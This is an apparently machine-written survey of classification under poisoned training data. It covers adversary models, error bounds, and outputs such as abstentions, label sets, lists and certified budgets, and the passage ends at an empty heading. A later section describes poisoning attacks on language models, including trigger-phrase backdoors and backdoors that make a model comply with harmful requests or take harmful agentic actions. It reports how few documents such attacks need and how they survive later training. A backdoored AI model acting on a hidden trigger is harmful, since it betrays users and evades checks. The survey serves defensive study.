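# Abstaining, lists and confidence for classifiers trained on possibly adversarial data

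## Classifiers, corrupted training data and the forms a prediction can take

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. A spam filter assigns "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, and a classifier in a hospital may assign one of a dozen diagnoses to a scan. In machine learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, computes the classifier from a training set (a collection of inputs with their labels). The classifier then labels new inputs.

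Training data often come from people with a stake in the classifier's decisions. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the examples of recommendation engines, fake-review detectors and spam filters. In each case, users generate part of the data, and the classifier's decisions have financial consequences. A company that wants its own product recommended, or a competitor's ranked lower, has a reason to tamper with the data. Such tampering is called data poisoning.

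A classifier that must return exactly one label for every input cannot mark cases where tampered training data may have decided the answer. Researchers have therefore developed other kinds of output. A classifier can answer "don't know" or return several labels. The learner can return several classifiers without choosing among them, or attach to each label a number that measures how much tampering the label withstands.

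### A learning problem with twenty examples

In this example, the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The true rule is "positive if above 10.5", so 1 to 10 are labelled negative (0) and 11 to 20 are labelled positive (1). Test inputs can be any number, including decimals such as 10.7. The learner has only the twenty labelled inputs and the fact that the true rule has the form "positive if above t" for some number t.

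The rules of that form make up the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers that the learner assumes contains the true rule. A rule's training error is the share of training examples that it mislabels. "Positive if above 12.5" mislabels 11 and 12, so its training error is 2 in 20. Every t from 10 up to but not including 11 gives a training error of zero, so even clean data leave the inputs strictly between 10 and 11 undecided. A standard way to learn is empirical risk minimisation, which means picking any rule in the class with the smallest training error.

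Low training error matters only as a guide to performance on new inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the usual way to formalize this, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. An unknown probability distribution generates inputs, the true rule f labels them, and the learner receives a random sample. The error of a classifier h is Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier has error at most ε. For a class of N rules, (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) clean examples are enough, and the learner can choose any rule in the class that fits them all. With a thousand rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 230 examples.

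The formula uses the number of rules, but there are infinitely many thresholds t. The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) replaces that number. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label one input either way, but given two inputs, no threshold makes the smaller positive and the larger negative, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "positive between s and t" have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one.

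All this assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class, which is called the realizable case. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, as Servedio points out, if a fresh coin toss decided every label, there would be nothing to learn. But the data may not be enough to confirm that the assumption holds. If the true rule were "positive between 10.5 and 20.5", the twenty examples would look the same, and every threshold that fits them would mislabel 25. A training error of zero also doesn't show that the data are clean. If an adversary relabels 11 as negative, every t from 11 up to 12 fits all twenty examples, while the true rule disagrees with one label.

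### What an adversary may do

A corrupted example is a training example that an adversary has added, replaced or relabelled. The corruption budget is the largest number or share of training examples that the adversary can corrupt. The effect of a given budget depends greatly on the kind of corruption.

Random mistakes are comparatively harmless. If each label flips independently with the same probability, learners for many classes can tolerate rates close to one half, because the mistakes don't consistently favor any particular wrong classifier. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a harsher model, now known as malicious noise, that Valiant had proposed in 1985. In this model, the adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability η and can replace it with any input and any label. Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions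 on the class, no learner can guarantee error ε unless the malicious rate is below ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing 90 percent accuracy therefore requires a malicious rate below one in eleven, however much data and computing time the learner has.

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) also let the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. This nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample before replacing, on average, a fraction η of it. It can therefore remove the most informative genuine examples, which a malicious adversary cannot do. Malicious noise roughly amounts to adding bad examples to an otherwise fair sample.

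Nasty noise is at least as hard to learn under as malicious noise at the same rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to examine whether it is strictly harder. The two hardly differ for a learner with unlimited computing time, since any class of finite VC dimension remains learnable under both, to an error proportional to η. For efficient learners, the answer depends on which assumptions about the inputs are allowed.

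- If the learner has to work for every input distribution, the two models are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one that reaches about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.
- If the input distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be as large as one likes. Given a standard cryptographic assumption (that one-way functions exist), for any factor r there is a class that efficient algorithms learn well at malicious rate η, while at nasty rate η/r no efficient algorithm gets even 51 percent accuracy.

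The construction that proves the gap hides a secret key in the labels. To obscure one bit of the key, a malicious adversary can only add an example that contradicts the genuine one, which reveals the tampering. A nasty adversary can replace the genuine example without being detected. Blanc and colleagues concede that the class is artificial, and they show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for learners that ignore contradictory pairs, which include many natural algorithms.

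The twenty-point example shows the factor of two. Suppose a learner minimises training error and an adversary wants it to label 13 negative. An adversary who can relabel examples only has to change the labels of 12 and 13 to negative, because "above 13.5" then makes one mistake and every threshold that labels 13 positive makes at least two. An adversary who can only add examples needs four copies of "13, negative" to outnumber the genuine labels of 11, 12 and 13.

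Relabelling alone, which leaves the inputs unchanged, is a restricted form of nasty noise. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) worked out the lowest error that any learner can guarantee in each model, given plenty of data. This error depends on whether the classifier must always give the same label to the same input or may answer at random with chosen probabilities.

| Adversary with rate η | Best error, fixed answers | Best error, random answers | The two at η = 10% |
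|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of that | 11.1%, 5.6% |
| Nasty | 2η | 1.5η | 20%, 15% |
| Relabelling only | 2η | η | 20%, 10% |

With fixed answers, then, a nasty adversary can't increase the worst-case error by changing inputs as well as labels. With random answers it can, although the error under a nasty adversary drops to η if the learner knows the input distribution. Fixed answers do worse than random ones because some single inputs carry a lot of probability. Blanc shows that fixed answers can do about as well as random ones when there are no such inputs.

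In a clean-label attack, the adversary can only add inputs of its choice with their correct labels. These additions can still harm some learners. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary look at n clean examples and then add correctly labelled ones. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data, can then have an expected error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 when the adversary adds n examples. By contrast, learners that minimise training error keep an expected error of order d log(n/d)/n, where d is the VC dimension, however many examples the adversary adds. This is because the true rule makes no errors on correctly labelled examples.

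That bound concerns the average error over test inputs, so an adversary may still be able to cause an error on a particular input. Suppose the learner in the twenty-point example places its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive example. On clean data, it finds the correct threshold, 10.5. If an adversary adds the input 10.4 with its correct label, negative, the threshold moves to 10.7. The learner then misclassifies 10.6, the input the adversary was targeting, though very few other inputs are affected.

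An instance-targeted attack corrupts the training data to cause an error on one particular test input. The adversary can have any of the powers described above. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define versions in which the adversary knows the test input in advance and replaces, relabels, adds or removes up to b examples. The learner doesn't know the test input in advance, so it has to protect against errors on every input. With two relabellings, an adversary can make the training-error minimiser fail on 13 or, by relabelling 8 and 9, on 8. No single threshold is wrong on both, so an ordinary attack can cause only one of these errors, while an instance-targeted adversary can cause whichever one matches the test input. Gao and colleagues show that learning remains possible if the budget is a vanishing share of the training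 set, but that a budget that stays a fixed share can, for some classes, push the expected error to one. Under an untargeted nasty adversary, the error can be held to 2η.

In a backdoor attack, the adversary corrupts the training data so that a secret feature of the input, called the trigger, sets off a hidden behaviour in the model, and later presents inputs that carry the trigger. Gao and colleagues therefore class backdoors as poisoning combined with an attack at test time. Checking the model on ordinary inputs may not reveal the backdoor, because those inputs lack the trigger.

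Finally, the adversary may supply most of the data. The genuine fraction, α, is the share of training data that is uncorrupted. Kearns and Li define only malicious rates below one half, the rate at which an adversary can make the labels as uninformative as coin flips. When α is below 1/2, the adversary can also imitate the genuine data using a different threshold. With α = 1/3, for example, it can add two sets of twenty examples, one labelled by the threshold 5.5 and one by 15.5, and the learner cannot tell which twenty of the sixty examples are genuine.

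These adversarial powers can be only partly ranked by strength. A guarantee against nasty noise also covers malicious noise and relabelling at the same rate, and a guarantee against arbitrary additions covers correctly labelled ones. But an adversary limited to relabelling cannot reproduce a clean-label attack, or vice versa, and targeting, triggers and a majority of bad data each change the problem in ways that a larger budget for ordinary corruption does not capture.

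### Five forms of output

The possible outputs differ in what counts as an error, and all but the plain label need a further figure beside the error rate.

| Output | What counts as an error | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| One label | The label is wrong | Nothing |
| A label or an abstention | The classifier gives a label and it is wrong | Coverage: the share of inputs that get a label |
| A label set | The true label is missing from the set | The size of the set |
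| A list of classifiers | No classifier on the list is accurate, that is, has error at most ε | The length of the list |
| A label with a certified budget | The label is wrong although the corruption stayed within the budget and the assumptions hold | The size of the budget, and how many inputs get a useful one |

The right-hand column is needed because every row after the first allows a useless answer that never counts as an error. A classifier can abstain or return every label on every input. A learner can list the whole hypothesis class, or give each label a budget so low that it guarantees nothing.

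An abstention is the answer "don't know" in place of a label. In the twenty-point example with clean data, a cautious classifier labels the inputs up to 10 and from 11 upwards, and abstains in between. The inputs it labels form the agreement region of the thresholds with zero training error, which is the set of inputs that all those thresholds label the same way. If one of the twenty examples might be corrupted, thresholds with one training mistake must also be considered, and the agreement region shrinks to the inputs up to 9 and from 12 upwards.

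A label set contains several labels for one input and is meant to include the true one. With many classes, this is more useful than abstaining, since a doctor can do more with two candidate diagnoses than with "don't know". With two classes, it has no advantage, because the set {0,1} rules nothing out and so gives the same information as an abstention.

Even with two classes, a list of classifiers differs from abstaining on individual inputs, because each classifier in the list labels all the inputs together. For the sixty examples with α = 1/3, the list of thresholds 5.5, 10.5 and 15.5 gives both labels to each of the ten inputs from 6 to 15. One trustworthy label showing that 8 is negative eliminates 5.5, and another showing that 13 is positive eliminates 15.5, which leaves only the true rule, 10.5. With ten separate sets {0,1}, the same two labels would settle only 8 and 13. Blanc and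 colleagues use a list in the same way inside one of their proofs. Their learner first recovers a short list of candidate keys from corrupted data, then tests the candidates on other examples to find the right one.

A list can cover the true label at every input and still fail the standard in the table. The pair "always positive" and "always negative" covers the true label at every input in any two-class problem, but each of the two classifiers is wrong on half of the twenty inputs. A list that meets the standard may also miss the true label on a few inputs, because an accurate classifier is allowed a few mistakes.

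In the format from Balcan and colleagues, the learner returns a label y and a certified budget for each test input. The budget is the largest amount of corruption, stated as a share of the training set, under which the guarantee on that prediction holds. The guarantee covers instance-targeted attacks. On the clean twenty examples, the learner can label 13 positive with a certified budget of 2 examples, or 10 percent, because any threshold that makes 13 negative contradicts the labels of 11, 12 and 13. The input 11 gets a budget of zero because its label is certain only if nobody has tampered with the data. The label of 10.7 is uncertain even if the data are clean, so the learner abstains by returning a negative budget, which carries no guarantee.

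Authors differ in what such a number guarantees. Balcan and colleagues offer a certificate of correctness, which guarantees that the label is right if the corruption stays within the budget and the true rule lies in the hypothesis class. Most earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, offers a certificate of stability, which guarantees only that corruption within the budget could not have changed the label. A learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative" would receive a certificate of stability for any budget, even though it is wrong on every positive input.

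A certificate of correctness is more useful to a user than a certificate of stability, but only the former assumes the realizable case, in which some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. Without that assumption, Balcan and colleagues can give only a weaker guarantee, under which an adversary within the budget can cause a mistake on an input only if every low-error rule in the class makes that mistake too.

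## Why a forced single label can be made wrong

Suppose an adversary can relabel two of the twenty training examples, and the learner receives a set in which 1 to 12 are negative and 13 to 20 are positive. The threshold 12.5 fits all twenty, but the true threshold may be 10.5, if the adversary relabelled 11 and 12 as negative, or 14.5, if it relabelled 13 and 14 as positive. The learner sees the same data in both cases. Since 13 is positive in the first case and negative in the second, a learner that must label it is wrong in one of them, whatever method it uses.

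The argument has three premises:

1. Two rules in the hypothesis class give the test input different labels.
2. Whichever of the two rules is true, an adversary within its budget can produce the same training set.
3. The learner has only that training set to go on and must return one label.

When the adversary relabels examples, the second premise can be checked by counting the examples on which the two rules disagree. The rules can lead to the same training set if they disagree on at most 2b examples, where the budget b is the number of labels the adversary can change, because the adversary only has to change half of the disputed labels under either rule. The thresholds 10.5 and 14.5 disagree on four examples, so a budget of two is enough.

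### Ways around the premises

Giving the learner the corruption budget, or even the exact number of corrupted examples, wouldn't let it choose between the two explanations of the data, because each involves exactly two false labels. The exact number would rule out the best-fitting threshold, 12.5, and leave only 10.5 and 14.5.

If the learner tosses a fair coin to label 13, it is wrong half the time in each case, instead of always wrong in one of them. That halves the worst-case error on this input but doesn't remove it.

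Side information can defeat the argument if the adversary can't tamper with it. One trusted label for 13 would be enough to determine the correct answer. A narrower hypothesis class would also be enough. If the learner knew that the threshold was 5.5, 10.5 or 15.5, any two candidates would disagree on at least five examples, so an adversary with a budget of two could not make them look alike.

More data from the same source helps only if the relabelling budget grows more slowly than the data. With 200 evenly spaced examples and two relabellings, the four disputed examples cover 2 percent of the range instead of 20 percent. With twenty relabellings, the disputed examples cover 20 percent again. This is why learning still works when the budget's share of the data shrinks toward zero, but not, in general, when that share stays fixed.

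The argument also depends on the added examples having false labels, because correctly labelled ones can only reduce the number of false rules that fit the data. The clean-label attack on the input 10.6 worked only because the twenty clean examples had already left its label undecided.

### How large the error gets

The same reasoning gives Kearns and Li's bound for malicious noise. Suppose two rules agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one that has probability ε. Genuine examples of the rare input make up a share (1 − η)ε of the training data. The adversary controls a share η and uses all of it to show the rare input with the false label. If η = (1 − η)ε, both labels of the rare input are equally frequent on average whichever rule is true, so more data does not help tell the rules apart. A classifier that always gives the same label to the same input therefore has error ε = η/(1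 − η) under one of the two rules, or about 11 percent when η is 10 percent.

A classifier that tosses a fresh coin each time the rare input comes up has half that error under both rules. Tossing one coin during training and keeping the result is less safe because the trained classifier has the full error if the toss picked the wrong label.

An instance-targeted adversary can do more damage, because it doesn't have to divide its budget among inputs. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that in the realizable case, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη when dη is small, where d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of training examples the adversary can replace.

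The proof of the lower bound starts from d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is common, and each of the others has probability η/2. In a sample of n examples, a given rare input appears ηn/2 times on average, and at least half of the time it appears no more than ηn times. In those cases, an adversary that knows which input the test will use can relabel every copy of it. The learner can then only guess, because the class allows any combination of labels and the other examples therefore don't help it infer the right one. The rare inputs together have probability (d − 1)η/2, which gives the bound its factor of d. An untargeted adversary with the same budget would have to spread that budget over all d − 1 rare inputs.

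The bounds are loose. The lower bound is dη/32, capped at 1 percent, and the upper bound is 42dη. A learner achieves the upper bound by training classifiers on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. For thresholds, where d = 1, with one corrupted example in 10,000, the guaranteed error lies between 0.0003 and 0.42 percent. Hanneke and colleagues leave the gap open. Their result establishes how the worst-case error scales with d and η, but it doesn't predict the error of a particular classifier.

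The vote also need not be a rule from the hypothesis class. For learners that must return a linear classifier in d dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as d³η. High dimension can hurt even when the inputs follow a simple, known distribution. Gao and colleagues consider inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, with linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre. In this setting, an adversary who corrupts a share of the training data of order 1/√d can stop learners that return such a classifier from reaching arbitrarily low error.

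All of this assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data. In the agnostic case, which drops this assumption, the usual measure is excess error, the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the class. Randomness matters much more here. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a problem about coins.

Suppose there is only one possible input, and a fair coin decides its label afresh each time. Without an attack, any prediction is wrong half the time. Now suppose a learner sees 10,000 examples and predicts the majority label. The number of positive labels will nearly always be within 150 of 5,000, so an adversary who knows the test label can make the opposite label the majority by changing about 150 labels, or 1.5 percent of the data. This raises the learner's error from 50 percent to almost 100 percent.

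Any other deterministic method has the same weakness, because its answer must switch from negative to positive at some point, and the adversary can pick a coin whose bias puts typical samples near that point. Hanneke and colleagues had stated their version of this result as an error at least twice the best rule's, which is equivalent for a fair coin.

The learner can avoid the switch by picking about 1/η examples at random, which is 67 when η is 1.5 percent, and predicting their majority label. On average only one of those examples is corrupted, and one changed label matters only when the vote is nearly tied. The excess error is therefore of order √η, or roughly 12 percentage points here. For a general hypothesis class, Chornomaz and colleagues have the learner choose a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, so a few corrupted examples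 shift the probabilities only slightly. They show that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

The learner doesn't need to keep its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any guarantee against an adversary who can't see those choices also holds, for a modified learner, against one who can. The data distribution is fixed before the learner makes its random choices, so nobody can tailor it to the point at which those choices make the learner switch labels. More data doesn't help, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the excess error keeps returning to order √(dη) as the sample grows.

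In practice the guarantee is very weak. With the constants in the proof, the upper bound on the excess error is below 100 percent only when dη is less than about four in a million.

### How little poison a large model needs

All these bounds shrink as the corruption budget shrinks, so they give little reason to worry about an adversary who can corrupt only a tiny share of the data. That share may be especially small for large language models, which first learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages. Earlier experiments on poisoning this first stage, called pretraining, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model.

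Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

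They measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase above 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200. It worked even though the 13-billion-parameter model had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

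Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined the attack's success when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The theory helps to explain why clean data offer so little protection. A trigger phrase resembles the rare inputs in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues, because the clean data contain almost nothing about it and so can't outweigh the poisoned data. The theory doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Its guarantees also don't cover models of this kind. Even if the corrupted share η is only 0.00016 percent, the upper bound 42dη exceeds 100 percent once the VC dimension d passes about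 15,000, which is very small for a network with billions of parameters.

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it does not support 250 as a general figure. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that affects how the model uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed of the training run. The number needed evidently varies with the behaviour and the training method.

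Making a model produce gibberish is also an easy goal for an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a much larger model. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

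Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In their own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poisoned models through the whole process. Backdoors that led to harmful actions survived clean later training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the attack succeeded more often in the larger ones. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so those tests didn't reveal the backdoors. This answers part of the objection about complex behaviour, though only for small models. In the main comparison, every model trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoned share, so the experiment isolates the effect of model size and doesn't test whether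 the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this access, rather than the exact number of documents, was always the main obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted through web comments has a 0.13 percent chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. The estimate comes from measurements of each stage, not from an attack on a deployed model.

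### What the other outputs give up

The other forms of output all drop the third premise, that the learner must return one unqualified label. Each has a drawback, which the original training set illustrates. In that set, 1 to 12 are labeled negative, 13 to 20 are labeled positive, and at most two labels are false.

An abstaining classifier leaves some inputs unlabeled. All thresholds with at most two training mistakes give the same labels to inputs up to 10 and from 15 upwards, so the classifier can label those safely. It has to answer "don't know" on 11, 12, 13 and 14. The adversary can no longer cause an error on those four inputs, but it can still prevent the classifier from giving a useful answer.

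Label sets are less precise than single labels, since the classifier has to return {0,1} on the four disputed inputs. With more classes, it could still rule out every label except the ones that the attack makes indistinguishable.

A learner can return a list of classifiers instead of choosing one. The thresholds 11.5 and 13.5 make a good list here, because whichever threshold from 10.5 to 14.5 is true, one of the two mislabels at most one of the twenty inputs. Someone then has to find out which of the two it is, using information that the adversary hasn't tampered with. But lists can remain useful even when most of the data are corrupted.

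With a certified budget, the learner still labels all twenty inputs, but it guarantees each label only if the adversary changed no more labels than the budget. It can call 11 negative with a certified budget of one, since a threshold that makes 11 positive contradicts the labels of both 11 and 12. If the true threshold is 10.5, that label is wrong, but the certificate is still valid because the adversary changed two labels. The user has to judge how much corruption is plausible. The argument from indistinguishable training sets also limits the budget any learner can certify.

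## Abstaining below a confidence threshold

The simplest abstaining classifier estimates the probability that its best label is right and outputs "don't know" when that probability is too low. Most classifiers can already produce such an estimate. For example, a neural network usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and users treat the largest score as the network's confidence in that label.

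### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c and a correct label has a loss of 0. If the most likely label has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and giving any other label has an expected loss at least as high. Abstaining therefore has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p is greater than c, so the best rule is to abstain when p is below 1 − c and give the most likely label otherwise. Because this rule minimizes the expected loss on every input, no other rule has a lower average loss. Chow (1970) described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, and researchers now call it Chow's rule.

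With two labels and c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of positive is above 80 percent, answers "negative" when it is below 20 percent, and abstains in between. It doesn't need the exact probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same answer. If c were 0.5 or more, abstaining would never be better than answering, because the more likely of the two labels always has a probability of at least 50 percent.

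Suppose a spam filter receives 100 emails in four groups, and its probabilities are exactly right. Its most likely label is correct for 98 percent of the 50 emails in group A, 90 percent of the 30 in group B, 75 percent of the 12 in group C and 55 percent of the 8 in group D. With c = 0.2, the expected results are as follows.

| Groups left unanswered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
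|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.6 | 10.6% | 10.6 |
| D | 92% | 7.0 | 7.6% | 8.6 |
| C and D | 80% | 4.0 | 5.0% | 8.0 |
| B, C and D | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 11.0 |

Chow's rule abstains on C and D, the groups below 80 percent, and that row has the lowest cost. Selective risk, the error rate among the inputs that the classifier answers, falls here as coverage falls. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this relation the risk-coverage trade-off. Abstaining has diminishing returns, since each abstention in group D prevents 0.45 errors on average, but each one in group B prevents only 0.1. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that, under the optimal rule, the slope of the curve of errors against abstentions equals the error probability at which the classifier stops answering.

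It is often hard to choose a penalty for abstaining. One alternative is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many inputs as possible. Another is to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three problems are solved by answering the inputs whose probability of error is below some threshold. The classifier may have to choose at random whether to answer inputs exactly at the threshold. For example, if the spam filter's selective risk must not exceed 6 percent, the filter can answer A, B and a random third of C.

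To apply such a threshold, the classifier only needs a score that ranks inputs correctly by their probability of error. An adversary who can change that ranking can therefore defeat all three versions.

### Probabilities learned from poisoned data

Chow's rule is optimal if the true probability of each label is known, but a learner has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates are wrong, even without an adversary, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), likewise calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, because they are inexact. Separate thresholds can help when the estimates for a whole class are too high or too low, but an adversary who writes part of the training data can choose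 the individual inputs on which the estimates go wrong.

In the twenty-point example, the rule "positive if above 10.5" determines every label. The true probability of the right label is therefore always 100 percent, and a classifier that knew the true probabilities would never abstain. The learner is uncertain only because it doesn't know the threshold t. If it treats every t between 10 and 11 as equally likely, it gives the input 10.55 a 55 percent chance of being positive and, with c = 0.2, abstains.

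Now an adversary adds a single example, 10.49, with its correct label, negative. The thresholds that still fit run from 10.49 to 11, a range of 0.51, and only 0.06 of that range lies below 10.55. The learner therefore gives 10.55 an 88 percent probability of being negative and answers "negative", which is wrong. The calculation would be sound if 10.49 were a random input, but the adversary picked it because it lies just below the true threshold. A learner that answers only when all the thresholds that fit the data give the same label would still abstain on 10.55.

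An adversary can also use false labels to reverse answers that the clean data strongly support. Suppose a spam filter estimates probabilities by counting, and its 10,000 training emails include five that advertise a certain product, all labelled spam. The adversary adds 45 emails that advertise the same product and labels them legitimate, which makes them less than half a percent of the training set. Now 45 of the 50 emails advertising the product are labelled legitimate, so the filter lets the next one through with 90 percent confidence.

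If g genuine examples resemble the test input, the adversary needs g(1 − c)/c false ones to produce a wrong answer that passes the threshold, and more than gc/(1 − c) to force an abstention. With five genuine examples and c = 0.2, that means 20 false examples for a wrong answer and 2 for an abstention. If the filter answers only above 95 percent, so that c = 0.05, the numbers become 95 and 1. A stricter threshold therefore makes wrong answers harder to produce but abstentions easier to force. Neither number depends on the size of the rest of the training set. If no genuine example resembles the input, as with a secret trigger, one false example is enough to make this filter completely confident in the wrong answer.

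Abstaining works better against an adversary who does not alter the training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, studied an attack that changes only the test input, moving a network's internal representation of it any distance in a random direction. This attack succeeds nearly half the time or more on at least one class if the classifier must always answer, because the classifier then has to divide the whole space among the classes, and at least one class gets no more than half.

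Their alternative copies the label of the nearest training example and abstains if none lies within a distance τ. The attack then rarely succeeds if the classes are well separated and the representation has many dimensions. A smaller τ means fewer errors but more abstentions. The method relies on correctly labelled training examples, since a planted example with a false label could be the nearest one. To guard against this, the algorithm can first delete every training example that lies too close to one with a different label. But this also deletes the planted example's genuine neighbours, so the adversary may still force an abstention.

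### Attacks on the confidence of neural networks

Neural networks don't estimate probabilities by counting similar examples, so only experiments can show how much poisoned data it takes to attack them. Most experiments so far have tested attacks meant to lower confidence.

In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) attacked systems that abstain unless a program called a certifier can prove that no small change to an image's pixels would change its label. The proof doesn't cover changes to the training data. It requires a clear margin between the top label's score and the other labels' scores, so the test is similar to a confidence threshold.

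For the attack, Lorenz and colleagues put a small white patch in the corner of some images, gave these images random labels and added them to the training set. Because the labels are random, the network can't learn a stable answer for patched images. On MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, the certifier approved 88.3 percent of patched images when the training data were clean. Adding 0.5 percent poisoned images cut this to 8.9 percent. With 1 percent poisoned images, they report 3.5 percent in one experiment and 15.6 percent in another with the same settings.

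Results on ordinary images gave little sign of the attack. With 1 percent poison, accuracy stayed at about 98 percent, and the share of images the certifier approved fell only from 87.5 to 86.6 percent. The attack also worked on photographs of German traffic signs, where the approved share of patched images fell from 47.3 to 13.1 percent.

The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, of up to 95 percentage points, but to achieve it the attacker had to control the training procedure as well as the data. With that control, the attacker could also keep accuracy on patched digits at 98.6 percent, so nearly all the labels the system withheld were correct.

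Two existing methods for detecting backdoors failed to find the backdoor, because they look for a trigger that pushes images toward one particular label. Another existing defence, removing the least active 75 percent of the neurons in one layer, raised the approved share of patched digits from 15.6 to 38 percent, still far below the 90.8 percent for ordinary digits.

There is less evidence about attacks that get wrong answers past the threshold. The closest comes from the same experiments, in networks trained to have wide margins. At the largest pixel change tested, the certifier approved 93.6 percent of patched digits. Accuracy on patched digits, averaged over the five sizes of pixel change, was 8.8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent expected from guessing, so most of the approved labels must have been wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training rewards a wide margin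 even when the labels are meaningless, so the network gives an arbitrary label with a wide margin. This result concerns margins, and they did not measure whether the networks' confidence scores also rose.

Language models are vulnerable to a similar attack. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. On the questions with the trigger, the training pushed the answer probabilities toward equality while keeping the model's original answer the most likely. Inserting a short piece of text as the trigger then raised uncertainty on 97.2 percent of new questions for one model and on all of them for the other three. The effect also appeared on medical exam questions, though for one model on only 57.2 percent of them.

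These success rates overstate how often the attack would cause an abstention. Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so many of the affected answers might still exceed a given confidence threshold. The attack also requires control of the fine-tuning objective, which someone who can only contribute training data doesn't have.

### What an abstention costs

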